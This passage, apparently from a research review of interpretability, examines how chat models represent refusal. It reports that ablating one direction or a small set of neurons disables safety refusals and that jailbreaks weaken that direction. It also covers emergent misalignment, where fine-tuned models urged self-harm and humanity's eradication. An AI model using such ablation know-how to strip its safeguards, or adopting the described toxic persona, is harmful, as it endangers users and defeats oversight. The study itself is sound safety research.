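An irrelevant head has little effect whether or not the main components are present, while a backup has a much larger effect once they are gone. When Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads by this change in effect, a randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best ranking based on the intact model reached 67%, and chance would give 50%. When they instead removed other groups of three heads, whose loss did about as much damage as losing the name movers, the rate fell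 to 40%. The method's results therefore depended on which heads were missing, not just on the amount of damage. Its main limitation is that an engineer has to know the main components before looking for their backups.

Some circuits seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports circuits in four models for animacy, meaning whether a noun refers to something alive. After each circuit was removed, the same search found almost nothing in the rest of the model. But the search could find only compact circuits, so it would have missed a backup made of many weak connections, which is the kind to expect if the behavior is spread out.

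### When separate effects do not add up

An engineer can check whether single effects are a fair summary by calculating

R = (effect of removing all the components together) − (sum of their single effects).

In the table above, R is 1 for the OR gate, 0 for the adder and −1 for the AND gate.

Kendiukhov calculated this gap for single-cell models, transformers that biologists train on gene activity in individual cells. After he allowed for measurement error, the gap was greater than zero in 10 of 16 comparisons, and its median size was 72.5% of the total effect. From the data, he could guarantee which component had the larger effect in 6.7% of pairs, and this share fell to 0.3% as he allowed for larger errors from interactions. The gap in a chat model could be much smaller or larger, because these are not language models and 16 comparisons are few. Kendiukhov recommends that anyone who ranks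 components by patching report the gap, which takes only one extra joint intervention.

A fixed correction would not repair a ranking, because the effect of removing components together can be smaller or larger than the sum of their single effects. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed pairs of related features from a single-cell model. The joint effect was typically about 0.74 times the sum, and it did not exceed the sum in any of the 20 pairs. For GPT-2's name movers and their backups, the joint effect was 1.9 times the sum.

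Rankings miss less when they are applied to common genetic variants, whose small effects mostly add up. Removing an attention head is more like deleting a gene, because the effect can depend on which other components are still present.

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, can assign credit when effects interact. The engineer removes the components one after another, records how much extra damage each removal does, and averages over all possible orders. In the OR gate, the first removal does no damage and the second does all of it, so each component gets 0.5. In the AND gate, the first removal does all the damage, and each component again gets 0.5. The values always add up to the total effect. With 368 heads, she can try only a small sample of the orders.

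The hybrids described in the previous section, which take a random half of their blocks of weights from the fine-tuned model, solve part of the problem in a similar way. If either of two blocks is enough to produce a behavior, each one makes a difference in the half of the hybrids that lack the other, so its estimated effect is 0.5. Removing one block at a time would give an estimate of zero. But if any one of eleven blocks is enough, a block makes a difference only when the other ten are all missing, which happens in about one hybrid in a thousand. For such a behavior, it is better to remove the known blocks and then look for others, as Gong and colleagues did with heads.

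### What the features leave out

A ranking of a sparse autoencoder's features leaves out its error, the part of each activation that it fails to rebuild. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) found that a linear function of the original activation predicted about half of this error and more than 90% of the variation in its size. Larger autoencoders mostly had trouble with the same passages of text as smaller ones. The unpredictable half seemed to contain fewer unlearned features than the predictable half, so a larger autoencoder may not remove it. That half still accounted for a proportional share of the damage to the model when the researchers replaced real activations with rebuilt ones.

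An autoencoder's reconstruction error can be small and still contain a whole behavior. Suppose an activation has a length of 100, and the component that makes the model refuse has a length of 10 and is perpendicular to the rest. That component is 10² / 100², or 1%, of the squared length. An autoencoder could therefore rebuild 99% of the activation, by the usual measure, and miss refusal completely. This is a realistic concern because autoencoders trained on general text mostly had no good feature for refusing harmful requests.

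The features an autoencoder does find need checking too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2025 experiment by Heap and colleagues, in which autoencoders found seemingly interpretable features in transformers with random weights.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku using attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another and the answer on a single prompt. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples were successes, and even those explained only a small part of what the model was doing. If graphs are easier to read when few features matter, the published examples will make behaviors look more concentrated than they usually are.

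The part of a behavior that the top-ranked components don't explain could come from a few large causes or many small ones. Geneticists faced the same question about missing heritability, the part of a trait's heritability that known genetic variants didn't explain. For height, larger studies showed that it came mostly from many variants with small effects.

The comparison with height fails in an important respect, because geneticists knew that the missing causes were variants in DNA and could count those variants before knowing which ones mattered. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, and part of the error may not consist of features at all. More data might therefore not shrink the unexplained remainder as larger samples did for height.

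Unlike the geneticists, engineers can also calculate the error exactly on every prompt, add it to a run or leave it out, and see what happens to the behavior. If a model stops giving harmful advice when an engineer deletes the error and keeps all the features, the advice depended on something the features missed. If deleting the error changes nothing, the features are probably enough to produce that behavior on those prompts, unless the error contained a backup.

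### Testing a chosen set

When components are chosen for having the largest measured effects, those measurements are too high on average. Suppose none of a model's 368 heads has any effect on a misbehavior rate of 40%, and an engineer collects 500 answers with each head removed in turn. By chance alone, the five lowest rates will average about 34.5%, as though each of those heads accounted for a seventh of the misbehavior. If she tests each of those five again on new prompts, the rates will average about 40%. She should choose heads on one set of prompts and report their effects only on another. The new prompts should also differ in wording and topic, because a head that responds to one phrase may pass a test in which every prompt contains that phrase.

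She also needs to know how much damage removing any five heads would do. Removing heads with large outputs can disrupt a model in many ways, and a model that can't write coherent sentences also gives harmful advice less often. The best comparison is with random sets of heads that match the chosen ones in number, depth and size of output. If removing the chosen set reduces the misbehavior more than removing any of 100 matched sets, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) describes a stricter control for an image model. The control replaces the change an ablation causes with a random change of the same size in the same place, so the disturbance is unrelated to what the block computed.

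Kendiukhov compared a ranking of the 324 attention heads in Geneformer, a single-cell model, with heads chosen at random. He ranked the heads by how well their attention matched known relationships between genes. He then removed the top 50 and measured how well the model predicted which genes would respond when biologists turned another gene down. The accuracy score went from 0.704 to 0.701, which was not a significant change. Removing 20 random heads lowered the score to 0.697, a small but clearly significant drop, even though those heads had much less effect on the model's raw outputs than the top-ranked ones. The ranking had picked out heads that mattered less for the task than random ones did. Without the random comparison, the first result could have suggested that the task hardly depends on attention heads.

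## Refusal: one direction, several, or many parts

Developers train chat models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon. Interpretability researchers have studied refusal more than any other safety behavior, so it is the best test so far of whether many components can produce a behavior through a few shared directions.

### One direction

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in open chat models. They found it by comparing activations on harmful and harmless requests. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when the researchers removed the direction, and started refusing harmless ones when they added it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes this finding as the basis for later methods of attacking and defending refusal.

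Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, repeated the removal in four models with 200 harmful prompts, and all four gave harmful answers much more often. They also tried six kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. All six weakened the activation along the refusal direction, by as much as 83%. The direction therefore seems to matter even when people only type prompts and no experimenter alters the activations.

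Comparing harmful with harmless requests can mix up the model's recognition of harm with its refusal to help. According to *Minionese*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and showed by intervention that the two work separately. A jailbreak could get a model to answer a request that it still represented as harmful.

### Several directions, and cones

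Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for refusal directions and found several that work independently. They also found cones, in which any mixture of the generating directions with positive weights also controls refusal. A model can therefore have infinitely many refusal directions, but a cone generated by five directions occupies only five dimensions of a space that has thousands, so it would still count as a narrow stage.

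Wollschläger and colleagues also showed that perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. Suppose a later layer reads the activation along a and writes its result along b. Removing a then weakens b too, even if the two are perpendicular. They therefore call directions independent only if intervening on one leaves the other unchanged, and some of the directions they found met this standard.

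Removing one direction disables refusal, even though several directions can cause it. Coalson and Hong conclude that the extra directions in ordinary models don't work as backups. A threshold could produce this pattern. Suppose three directions contribute 4, 3 and 3 on a harmful request, and the model refuses when the total reaches 8. Removing any one of them lowers the total to 6 or 7, so the model complies. On a harmless request, where all three contribute nothing, an experimenter can make the model refuse by adding 8 along any one of them, at least twice what that direction contributes on the harmful request.

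Coalson and Hong repeatedly found the direction a model was using to refuse, blocked it, and trained the model to refuse without it. The resulting models had several directions that could each cause refusal on its own, and the six jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average. Training therefore partly determines how many directions refusal depends on, much as sparse training changed the size of circuits for simple tasks.

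### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, sometimes because they can't do what the user wants or don't understand the question. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected prompts for eleven kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*. These included hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions, questions that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. They computed a direction for each kind in chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

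In Gemma, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. It was 0.92 for hate speech and crimes, but −0.06 for incomplete questions and mistaken refusals. When the researchers recomputed a direction from other prompts of the same kind, the similarity averaged at least 0.97, so the differences between kinds aren't just noise.

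Yet adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. At the highest strength, each made Gemma refuse about 90% or more of both harmful and harmless prompts. Joad and colleagues compare this to a single control knob. The comparison fits the other models less well, because the direction for incomplete questions made Llama refuse only 65% of harmful prompts, and Qwen 50%.

The directions differed mostly in how the model refused. A judge classified all of Gemma's refusals as citing the model's own limits when the direction came from questions that treat the model as a person, and as citing harm, law or ethics when it came from general safety prompts.

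Different directions can act like one dial because adding a direction and removing it depend differently on the angle. Suppose later layers decide whether to refuse by reading how far the activation lies along a direction w. Let d be the direction for one kind of refusal, and let c be its similarity to w, with both directions of length 1. Adding α units of d raises the reading by

αc.

If c is 0.5, the experimenter only has to push twice as hard along d to get the same effect as with w. The part of d that is perpendicular to w doesn't change the reading, so it can affect the wording without affecting the decision.

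Now suppose the activation has length L along w, and the experimenter removes d instead. The activation's component along d is cL, and removing it lowers the reading by

c²L.

When c is 0.5, three-quarters of the signal remains, and the experimenter can't make up for the poor match by removing more. A direction can therefore be sufficient for refusal but far from necessary.

Gemma behaved much like this. Each direction could make it refuse almost everything, but removing any one of them reversed at most about 14% of its refusals on a mixed set of 227 prompts, and removing the hate speech direction reversed 0.4%. The directions differed more at lower strengths. At one of these, Gemma refused between 38% and 82% of harmless prompts, depending on the direction, as we would expect if some directions lie closer to w than others. The directions look similar at the highest strength partly because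 refusal rates can't exceed 100%.

The formula doesn't explain all of the results. The direction from general safety prompts reversed only 1.8% of the refusals in the mixed set. In a separate test, another direction derived from safety prompts removed at least 85% of Gemma's refusals of each kind of harmful request. Small differences in how researchers compute a direction evidently matter more when they remove it than when they add it. The second direction still left 34 to 45% of the refusals of impossible, ambiguous, incomplete or humanizing requests. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a large common component but don't all reduce to one direction.

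They looked for this common component with sparse autoencoders, by listing the 1,000 features most associated with each kind of refusal in Gemma. Any two lists for the same layer shared between 73% and 98% of their features. This overlap may overstate how much the kinds have in common, because they compared most kinds against the same pool of harmless prompts. A feature that happens to be rare in that pool would rank high on every list made with it.

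In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, Khindkar and Povarova (2026) added Gemma's direction for harmful content when asking it about its hidden instructions, which it already refused to reveal. Gemma still mostly refused, but its use of words and phrases about harm and illegality rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. With random directions of the same strength, the rate was 1.1 to 2.2.

They also asked whether the two kinds of refusal use separate circuits or two detectors that feed one shared stage. Suppressing 250 features associated with harmful content lowered refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Suppressing 250 features associated with questions about the model lowered refusals of those questions from 100% to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95%. Suppressing random features changed neither rate.

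Khindkar and Povarova favor separate circuits, but they used only 10 to 20 prompts of each kind, too few to settle the question. The drop to 35% came mostly from the model giving evasive answers instead of formal refusals, and a judge found little change in how much the model complied. In a later layer, suppressing the features for harmful content also weakened refusals of questions about the model. Khindkar and Povarova attribute this to late layers producing the language of refusal, but it would also happen if both kinds of refusal shared a late stage.

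### Heads and neurons

Other researchers have looked for the components that produce refusal. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, gave every head and neuron an on-off switch and used gradient descent to find a small set that refusal depends on. Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, looked for neurons that respond more strongly to unsafe prompts than to safe ones in each of six languages. The table gives the rate of harmful answers before and after each group removed its set:

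| Study | Model | Components removed | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 3.03% of heads and 0.79% of neurons | 0.8% | 96.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.32% of neurons | 0.8% | 96.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.89% of heads | 0.8% | 60.2% |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.12% of neurons | 16.4% | 69.1% |
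| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15% of neurons | 26.5% | 71.6% |

Refusal looks very concentrated by these figures, though less so in heads than in neurons, so here too the answer depends on the kind of component. Removing 8.89% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 91 of 1,024, had a much smaller effect than removing a third of a percent of the neurons. Both groups use "neuron" broadly, to mean any output of certain weight matrices.

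Yu and colleagues checked that the altered models could still do other tasks. Llama lost 5.5 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when they removed the set of heads and neurons together. But their search chose components for their effect on refusal, so it may have found a combination that the model doesn't normally use to refuse, much as another search found a circuit for the nonsense task.

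Their evidence that a small circuit is sufficient for refusal is weaker. When they kept only 0.32% of Llama's heads and 1.38% of its neurons, the model gave no harmful answers, but a model too damaged to write sensible text would also give none.

Xie and colleagues compared their sets of neurons with random sets of the same size, spread over the same parts of the model. Removing the random sets left the rate of harmful answers at 17.6% in Qwen and 24.2% in Llama, close to the original rates. This control is useful, but it doesn't match the sets by the size of their outputs, and the search favored neurons whose activation changes a lot between safe and unsafe prompts.

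Individual heads seem to matter much less. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) used harmful requests and politically censored topics to study how three models get from recognizing a sensitive topic to refusing. In each model, one head in a middle layer seems to start the process, and later heads strengthen the signal. Disabling the first head weakened the contribution of 10 of the 14 later heads Frank tested across the three models.

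The first head nevertheless accounts for only a small part of the effect. Frank replaced its output on sensitive prompts with its output on matched harmless ones, which removed 1.1% of the difference in the model's predictions in Qwen3-8B, 3.4% in Phi-4-mini and 8.5% in Gemma-2-2B. In a further test, Phi-4-mini refused all 30 harmful prompts both with and without that head. It still refused 18 with 26 heads removed across several layers. Gemma-2-2B still refused 29 of 30 with a whole group of heads disabled.

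In Qwen3-8B, a ranking of heads by direct contribution to the output would also have missed the first head, which came 292nd out of 1,152. An engineer who took the top ten would have found several heads that carry the signal but not the one that seems to trigger it.

### Refusal in other languages

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, report that Wang and colleagues (2026) computed a refusal direction from English prompts and found that it generalized to other languages. If so, the direction can't just be raising the score of an English word such as "Sorry".

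*Safety Kernel* supports the same conclusion. Xie and colleagues listed 5,000 neurons for each of English, Chinese, Italian, Korean, Thai and Bengali, and kept those that appeared on all six lists. In Qwen, this left about 1,050 of roughly 880,000 neurons. Six random lists of 5,000 would almost certainly have no neuron in common. In Qwen, removing just the shared neurons had 87% of the effect of removing each language's full list, compared with 90% in Llama.

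Xie and colleagues also tested whether these neurons could strengthen refusal. They averaged the neurons' activations during safe refusals in English and Chinese, then added this average while the models processed harmful prompts in other languages. The rate of harmful answers fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen, from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama and from 5.2% to 3.2% in Gemma. The evidence that the shared neurons are necessary for refusal is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they are sufficient for it.

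Upadhyaya and Sikdar found that safety and language are less separate than this suggests. They used sparse autoencoders on models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with prompts in eight languages. In each layer they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one, and the five that best identified the prompt's language. The safety features pointed in similar directions to the language features in the late layers of Llama and Qwen, but the two remained largely separate in Gemma.

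Because of this overlap, interventions on the safety features could also change the language in which a model answered, in one case completely. The size of the effect depended on how closely the safety and language features were aligned. An engineer who tests a change to refusal only in English could easily miss this damage.

The findings are compatible, because a model can have some refusal components that all languages share and others tied to particular languages. Only about 9% of the Qwen neurons that appeared on at least one of the six lists in *Safety Kernel* appeared on all six. Upadhyaya and Sikdar looked at just five features of each type per layer, so they may have missed a larger shared set.

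### Is the narrow stage necessary?

When a model is asked directly for harmful help, the evidence suggests that refusal depends on many components acting through a narrow stage. Removing one well-chosen direction disables refusal in ordinary models, even with all the heads, neurons and weights still in place. This should have had little effect if refusal were spread out at every stage. But Phi-4-mini still refused most harmful requests after Frank removed 26 heads.

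In the models tested so far, the narrow stage is both necessary and sufficient for refusing these requests. By contrast, most of the directions for particular kinds of refusal are sufficient but hardly necessary. Refusals of impossible or incomplete requests depend only partly on the safety direction. Coalson and Hong's training also shows that a model can learn to refuse without relying on any particular direction.

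It is less clear where in the model the narrow stage lies. Experimenters usually remove the direction from the whole model, which can't show at what depth refusal starts to depend on it. A 2026 replication in Llama-3.1-8B found that no single layer was indispensable. Removing the direction from every layer except the most influential one gave the same result on 100 harmful requests as removing it from all of them. This could mean that several layers each add the refusal signal, or that one layer adds it to the running vector and it remains visible in all the later ones. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

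There is more direct evidence of backups among features. Prakash and colleagues (2026), cited by Joad and colleagues, found refusal features that stay inactive until an experimenter suppresses earlier ones. This resembles the self-repair that other researchers have seen in simpler tasks.

The comparison with genetics fits refusal fairly well. Heads and neurons seem to affect refusal through a few directions, much as peripheral genes are thought to affect a trait through core genes. The head that starts the process resembles a peripheral master regulator, a gene that influences many core genes. The evidence for refusal is better in one respect, because experimenters can remove the few directions and watch the behavior disappear, whereas geneticists often don't know which genes are core.

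The comparison with genetics is weaker for effect sizes. Removing about 0.1% of Qwen's neurons raised the rate of harmful answers by 53 percentage points, which is more like the effect of deleting important genes than the small effects of common variants.

Most of the evidence also comes from models with fewer than 10 billion weights. Frank compared smaller and larger models in four families, up to 72 billion weights, and the strongest single head had a smaller effect in the larger model every time. Joad and colleagues warn that models with 70 billion weights or more may have more redundant circuitry, so directions that have much the same effect in small models might have different effects in large ones.

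## Misaligned behavior put in by fine-tuning

Chat training teaches a model many things besides refusal, which makes refusal hard to isolate. Researchers can isolate misaligned behavior more easily by fine-tuning an ordinary model on bad examples and comparing the result with the original.

### The insecure-code experiment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Copies trained on secure code did not show it.

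Betley and colleagues measured the effect with eight open-ended questions, none of them about code. Another model graded each answer from 0 to 100, once for alignment with human values and once for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that, by this measure, about 20% of the fine-tuned GPT-4o's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.7% for an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

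*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports that fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance or any of five other subjects caused more misalignment than fine-tuning on the code did. The results were similar for a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so emergent misalignment can't simply be the loss of that training.

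### Small adapters and a shared direction

Turner and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest setting that produces the effect. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of that work, the effect appeared in models with as few as 500 million weights, and a rank-1 adapter on a single weight matrix was enough to cause it. One model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining coherent 99% of the time.

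A rank-1 adapter is the thinnest possible kind. It adds the product of a column b and a row a to the matrix W, so for an input x the output becomes

Wx + (a·x)b.

Training chooses the vectors a and b, but what it adds to the matrix's output is a multiple of b on every prompt. If the matrix writes to the running vector, all the effects of fine-tuning enter along that one direction, and holding the matrix's output along b at its original value would undo them. The setup therefore guarantees a narrow stage. The experiment shows that one direction can be enough to cause broad misalignment, but a model free to change all its weights might use many directions.

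Soligo and colleagues (2025) looked for a direction that separately trained models share. In a fine-tuned Qwen model, they subtracted the average activation on aligned answers from the average on misaligned ones. Adding this direction to the original model made it misaligned, and removing it from several fine-tuned models made them more aligned. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that directions from models with different training data mostly had a similarity above 0.8.

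### Persona features

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features whose activation rose most after fine-tuning on bad examples, added each one to the original model, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. In ordinary text, the strongest feature, which they call the toxic persona, activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others activate on sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

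Adding the toxic persona made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation also separated every misaligned model examined from every aligned one.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious one because this makes those answers more probable. The same character would also behave badly in other situations. In line with this, reasoning models that they had rewarded for bad answers sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

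The selection favored features that have a large effect when forced, so finding ten among 2.1 million does not show that the behavior is concentrated. Many directions can be sufficient for a behavior without being necessary, as with the directions for different kinds of refusal. Subtracting a feature gives better evidence, but a strong enough subtraction does more than undo the fine-tuning, because it pushes the activation below its original level. The share of the effect that passes through the toxic persona feature is therefore unknown. Adding that feature caused more recommendations of illegal acts but no more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the mixture of behaviors in any fine-tuned model.

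### Five attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, examined whether separately trained models also rely on the same attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. They trained each copy with a rank-32 adapter for about 340 to 400 steps.

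They computed a misalignment direction for each copy at layer 23, using 50 prompts that each had an aligned and a misaligned answer. Then, for each of the 368 heads in earlier layers, they put that head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this turned the activation at layer 23 toward the misalignment direction.

Three heads, two in layer 21 and one in layer 18, were among the top five in all three copies. If the rankings were random, the chance of even one such head would be less than 1 in 1,000. But the copies started from the same weights, and some heads may have an unusually large influence on layer 23 after any fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a copy on good medical advice, but they don't report a ranking of its heads, which would have helped settle this.

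They then let the fine-tuned models write answers while replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with what the original model would have produced on the same text:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | With top five heads restored | With five random heads restored | Reduction from top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% | 41% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% | 75% |
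| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% | 73% |

For each model, the random figure is an average over ten sets with the same number of heads in each layer as the chosen set. The chosen heads beat all ten sets in every model, but with only ten sets the p-value for a single model can't be lower than 1/11, or about 0.09. The differences from the random average are more convincing. They were 42.8 percentage points for the financial model, 31.5 for the sports model, and 10.6 for the medical model, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 20.2 for the medical model. The answers did not become less coherent, so removing the heads had not simply broken the models.

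Haseeb and Tahir tested the heads on prompts they had not used to choose them, which avoids the main error in such rankings. However, they used only nine of these prompts, with 16 answers to each. They did not repeat the restoration on a broader set of 168 prompts, where the intact models gave misaligned answers less often, 27% to 35% of the time.

The three shared heads also seem to have a similar function in each model. When the researchers moved these heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model to another, the transplanted outputs affected the receiving model's preference for misaligned answers 59% to 119% as much, on average, as its own heads' outputs did. They measured this preference on fixed answers that the medical model had written, which may favor that model's style.

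Restoring a head's output also undoes the effects of changed weights in earlier layers on that output, so the experiment doesn't show that the important weights lie in five heads. Thousands of altered weights in earlier layers could act through those heads.

### The misaligned answers that remain

With five heads restored, between 11% and 23% of the answers were still misaligned. A few strong components that the search did not cover could account for these answers. The search left out all neurons and the heads in the last 13 of the 36 layers, although the adapters had changed both.

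Many weak heads could also account for it. Haseeb and Tahir put the outputs of all five of the strongest heads into the original model together. By their figures, this moved the activation at layer 23 along the misalignment direction 22% as far as the whole fine-tuning did in the medical model, 48% in the financial model and 52% in the sports model. About half or more of the movement came from elsewhere. In the financial model, a random set of five heads from the same layers moved the activation about 5% as far as the whole fine-tuning did. Those four layers have 59 heads besides the five strongest. If the random set was typical and the heads' effects simply add, those 59 would contribute about 60%, compared with 48% from the five strongest. This estimate depends on one random set, but it shows how a short list of strong heads could leave out most of the total effect.

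The misalignment rate fell by more than expected from these shares, dropping 75% in the financial model. A threshold could explain this, as it could for refusal. If an answer turns harmful only once the signal is strong enough, removing half the signal can prevent most of the harmful answers. Other heads may also have compensated for the restored ones, in which case the five heads matter more than the table shows.

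Restoring the next five heads, then the next twenty, would help distinguish these explanations. A slow, steady decline in the rate of misaligned answers would suggest that many heads each have a weak effect. If restoring more heads did not change the rate, the remaining cause would probably lie in the neurons or the later layers.

### One rate, several behaviors

The remaining answers might also be misaligned in a different way from the ones that disappeared. A single rate can't show this. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and dangerous advice, in eight models that they fine-tuned on each of 13 datasets. For each behavior they calculated

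(rate after fine-tuning − rate before) / (1 − rate before),

which is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if the model always shows the behavior afterward.

Across the 104 fine-tuned models, the rate on Betley's eight questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the average change, but it was less useful for predicting which behaviors had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behavior. The largest difference within each pair had a median of 0.28, four times what resampling the test questions would produce. Models trained on insecure code averaged a rate of zero on the eight questions but a change of 0.18 in discrimination. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the variation.

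Medical diagnoses can have the same problem, as when a genetic study of type 2 diabetes combines the causes of several metabolic disorders. Suppose a model gives four equally common kinds of misaligned answers, each caused by a different attention head. Restoring any one head would remove a quarter of the misaligned answers, so misalignment would appear to have four moderate causes, even though each kind of answer has only one.

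Combining several behaviors can make them look spread across more components, but only to a limited extent. If eight behaviors each depended on five attention heads, together they would involve at most 40. Proponents of the omnigenic model made a similar argument about schizophrenia.

### How much depends on the training data

Small features of the fine-tuning data can determine whether emergent misalignment appears. In *TAME*, Masud and Parvez (2026) scored each token in the training answers by how much fine-tuning had raised its probability. They then fine-tuned fresh models without training on the high-scoring tokens. Emergent misalignment fell by a factor of 23 in a Llama model and 36 in a Qwen model, while leaving out an equal number of random tokens changed nothing. In the Llama model, the high-scoring tokens seemed to relate more to how confidently the answers gave bad advice than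 to their subject.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that the length of the training answers also affects misalignment. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Forty safe examples seemed to remove the misalignment, and the model stayed aligned even through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They also looked for the sudden turn in the adapter's weights that Turner and colleagues had reported at the onset of misalignment, but found no pattern that consistently matched the model's behavior, with either a rank-1 or a rank-32 adapter.

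Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from the training data and needs no special mechanism. They took 822 prompts from a public collection of chats and measured how close the original model's activations on each prompt were to its average activation on the fine-tuning data. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. They averaged the answers' scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and used the best layer for each model, so predictions for single prompts would be less accurate. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also found that activations recorded before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned a model's answers would be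 afterward.

A concentrated mechanism could produce the same pattern. A rank-1 adapter adds (a·x)b, and the factor a·x will usually be larger when x resembles the inputs in the training data. The adapter would then push activations further along b for prompts close to that data than for distant ones, even though its whole effect follows one direction. So a prompt's distance from the training data can help predict whether it brings out the behavior without showing how many components produce it.

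Li and colleagues present more serious evidence against a universal direction. In an Olmo model, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. The format of the data seems to explain part of the difference. When they rewrote the medical advice as code without changing its content, the resulting direction in a Qwen model had a similarity of only 0.46 to the original one.

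Drake and Eberstadt found little overlap even among kinds of advice. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. Correcting for this lowered the similarity between the financial and sports directions from 0.57 to 0.04. For comparison, directions from separate runs on the same insecure code had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. Misalignment may therefore follow a few directions within each model, but not the same ones in every model.

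### Adapters and full fine-tuning

Much of the evidence for concentration comes from low-rank adapters, which limit how a model can change. Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code either with a rank-32 adapter or by changing all the weights. With the adapter, 3.4% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The 0.3% rate was about the same as after training on secure code, although the fully fine-tuned model did learn to write insecure code. The adapter's effect appeared in four of five training runs.

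In a single series of runs, the rate fell from 10.4% with a rank-1 adapter to 1.3% with a rank-64 one. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the coding flaws separately, so it strengthens an existing tendency toward bad behavior that also makes insecure code more likely. This may not hold for other models, since the two smaller Qwen models they tested had low rates at every rank.

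They also measured how much of the weight change in a group of late layers lay along the misalignment direction. The share was 3.7 times what a random direction would receive with the adapter, and 1.4 times with full fine-tuning. The running vector has 5,120 dimensions, so a random direction would receive 1/5,120 of the squared size of the change. Even with the adapter, then, the misalignment direction received only about 0.07%.

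Fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave a different result. Models gave misaligned answers about 22% of the time after full fine-tuning and 25% with an adapter, so emergent misalignment does not require an adapter. Drake and Eberstadt approximated the full change in the weights using only its strongest components, keeping 1, 4, 16 and more. Misalignment rose steadily with the number they kept, which shows that the change responsible for it was spread over many components of the weight matrices.

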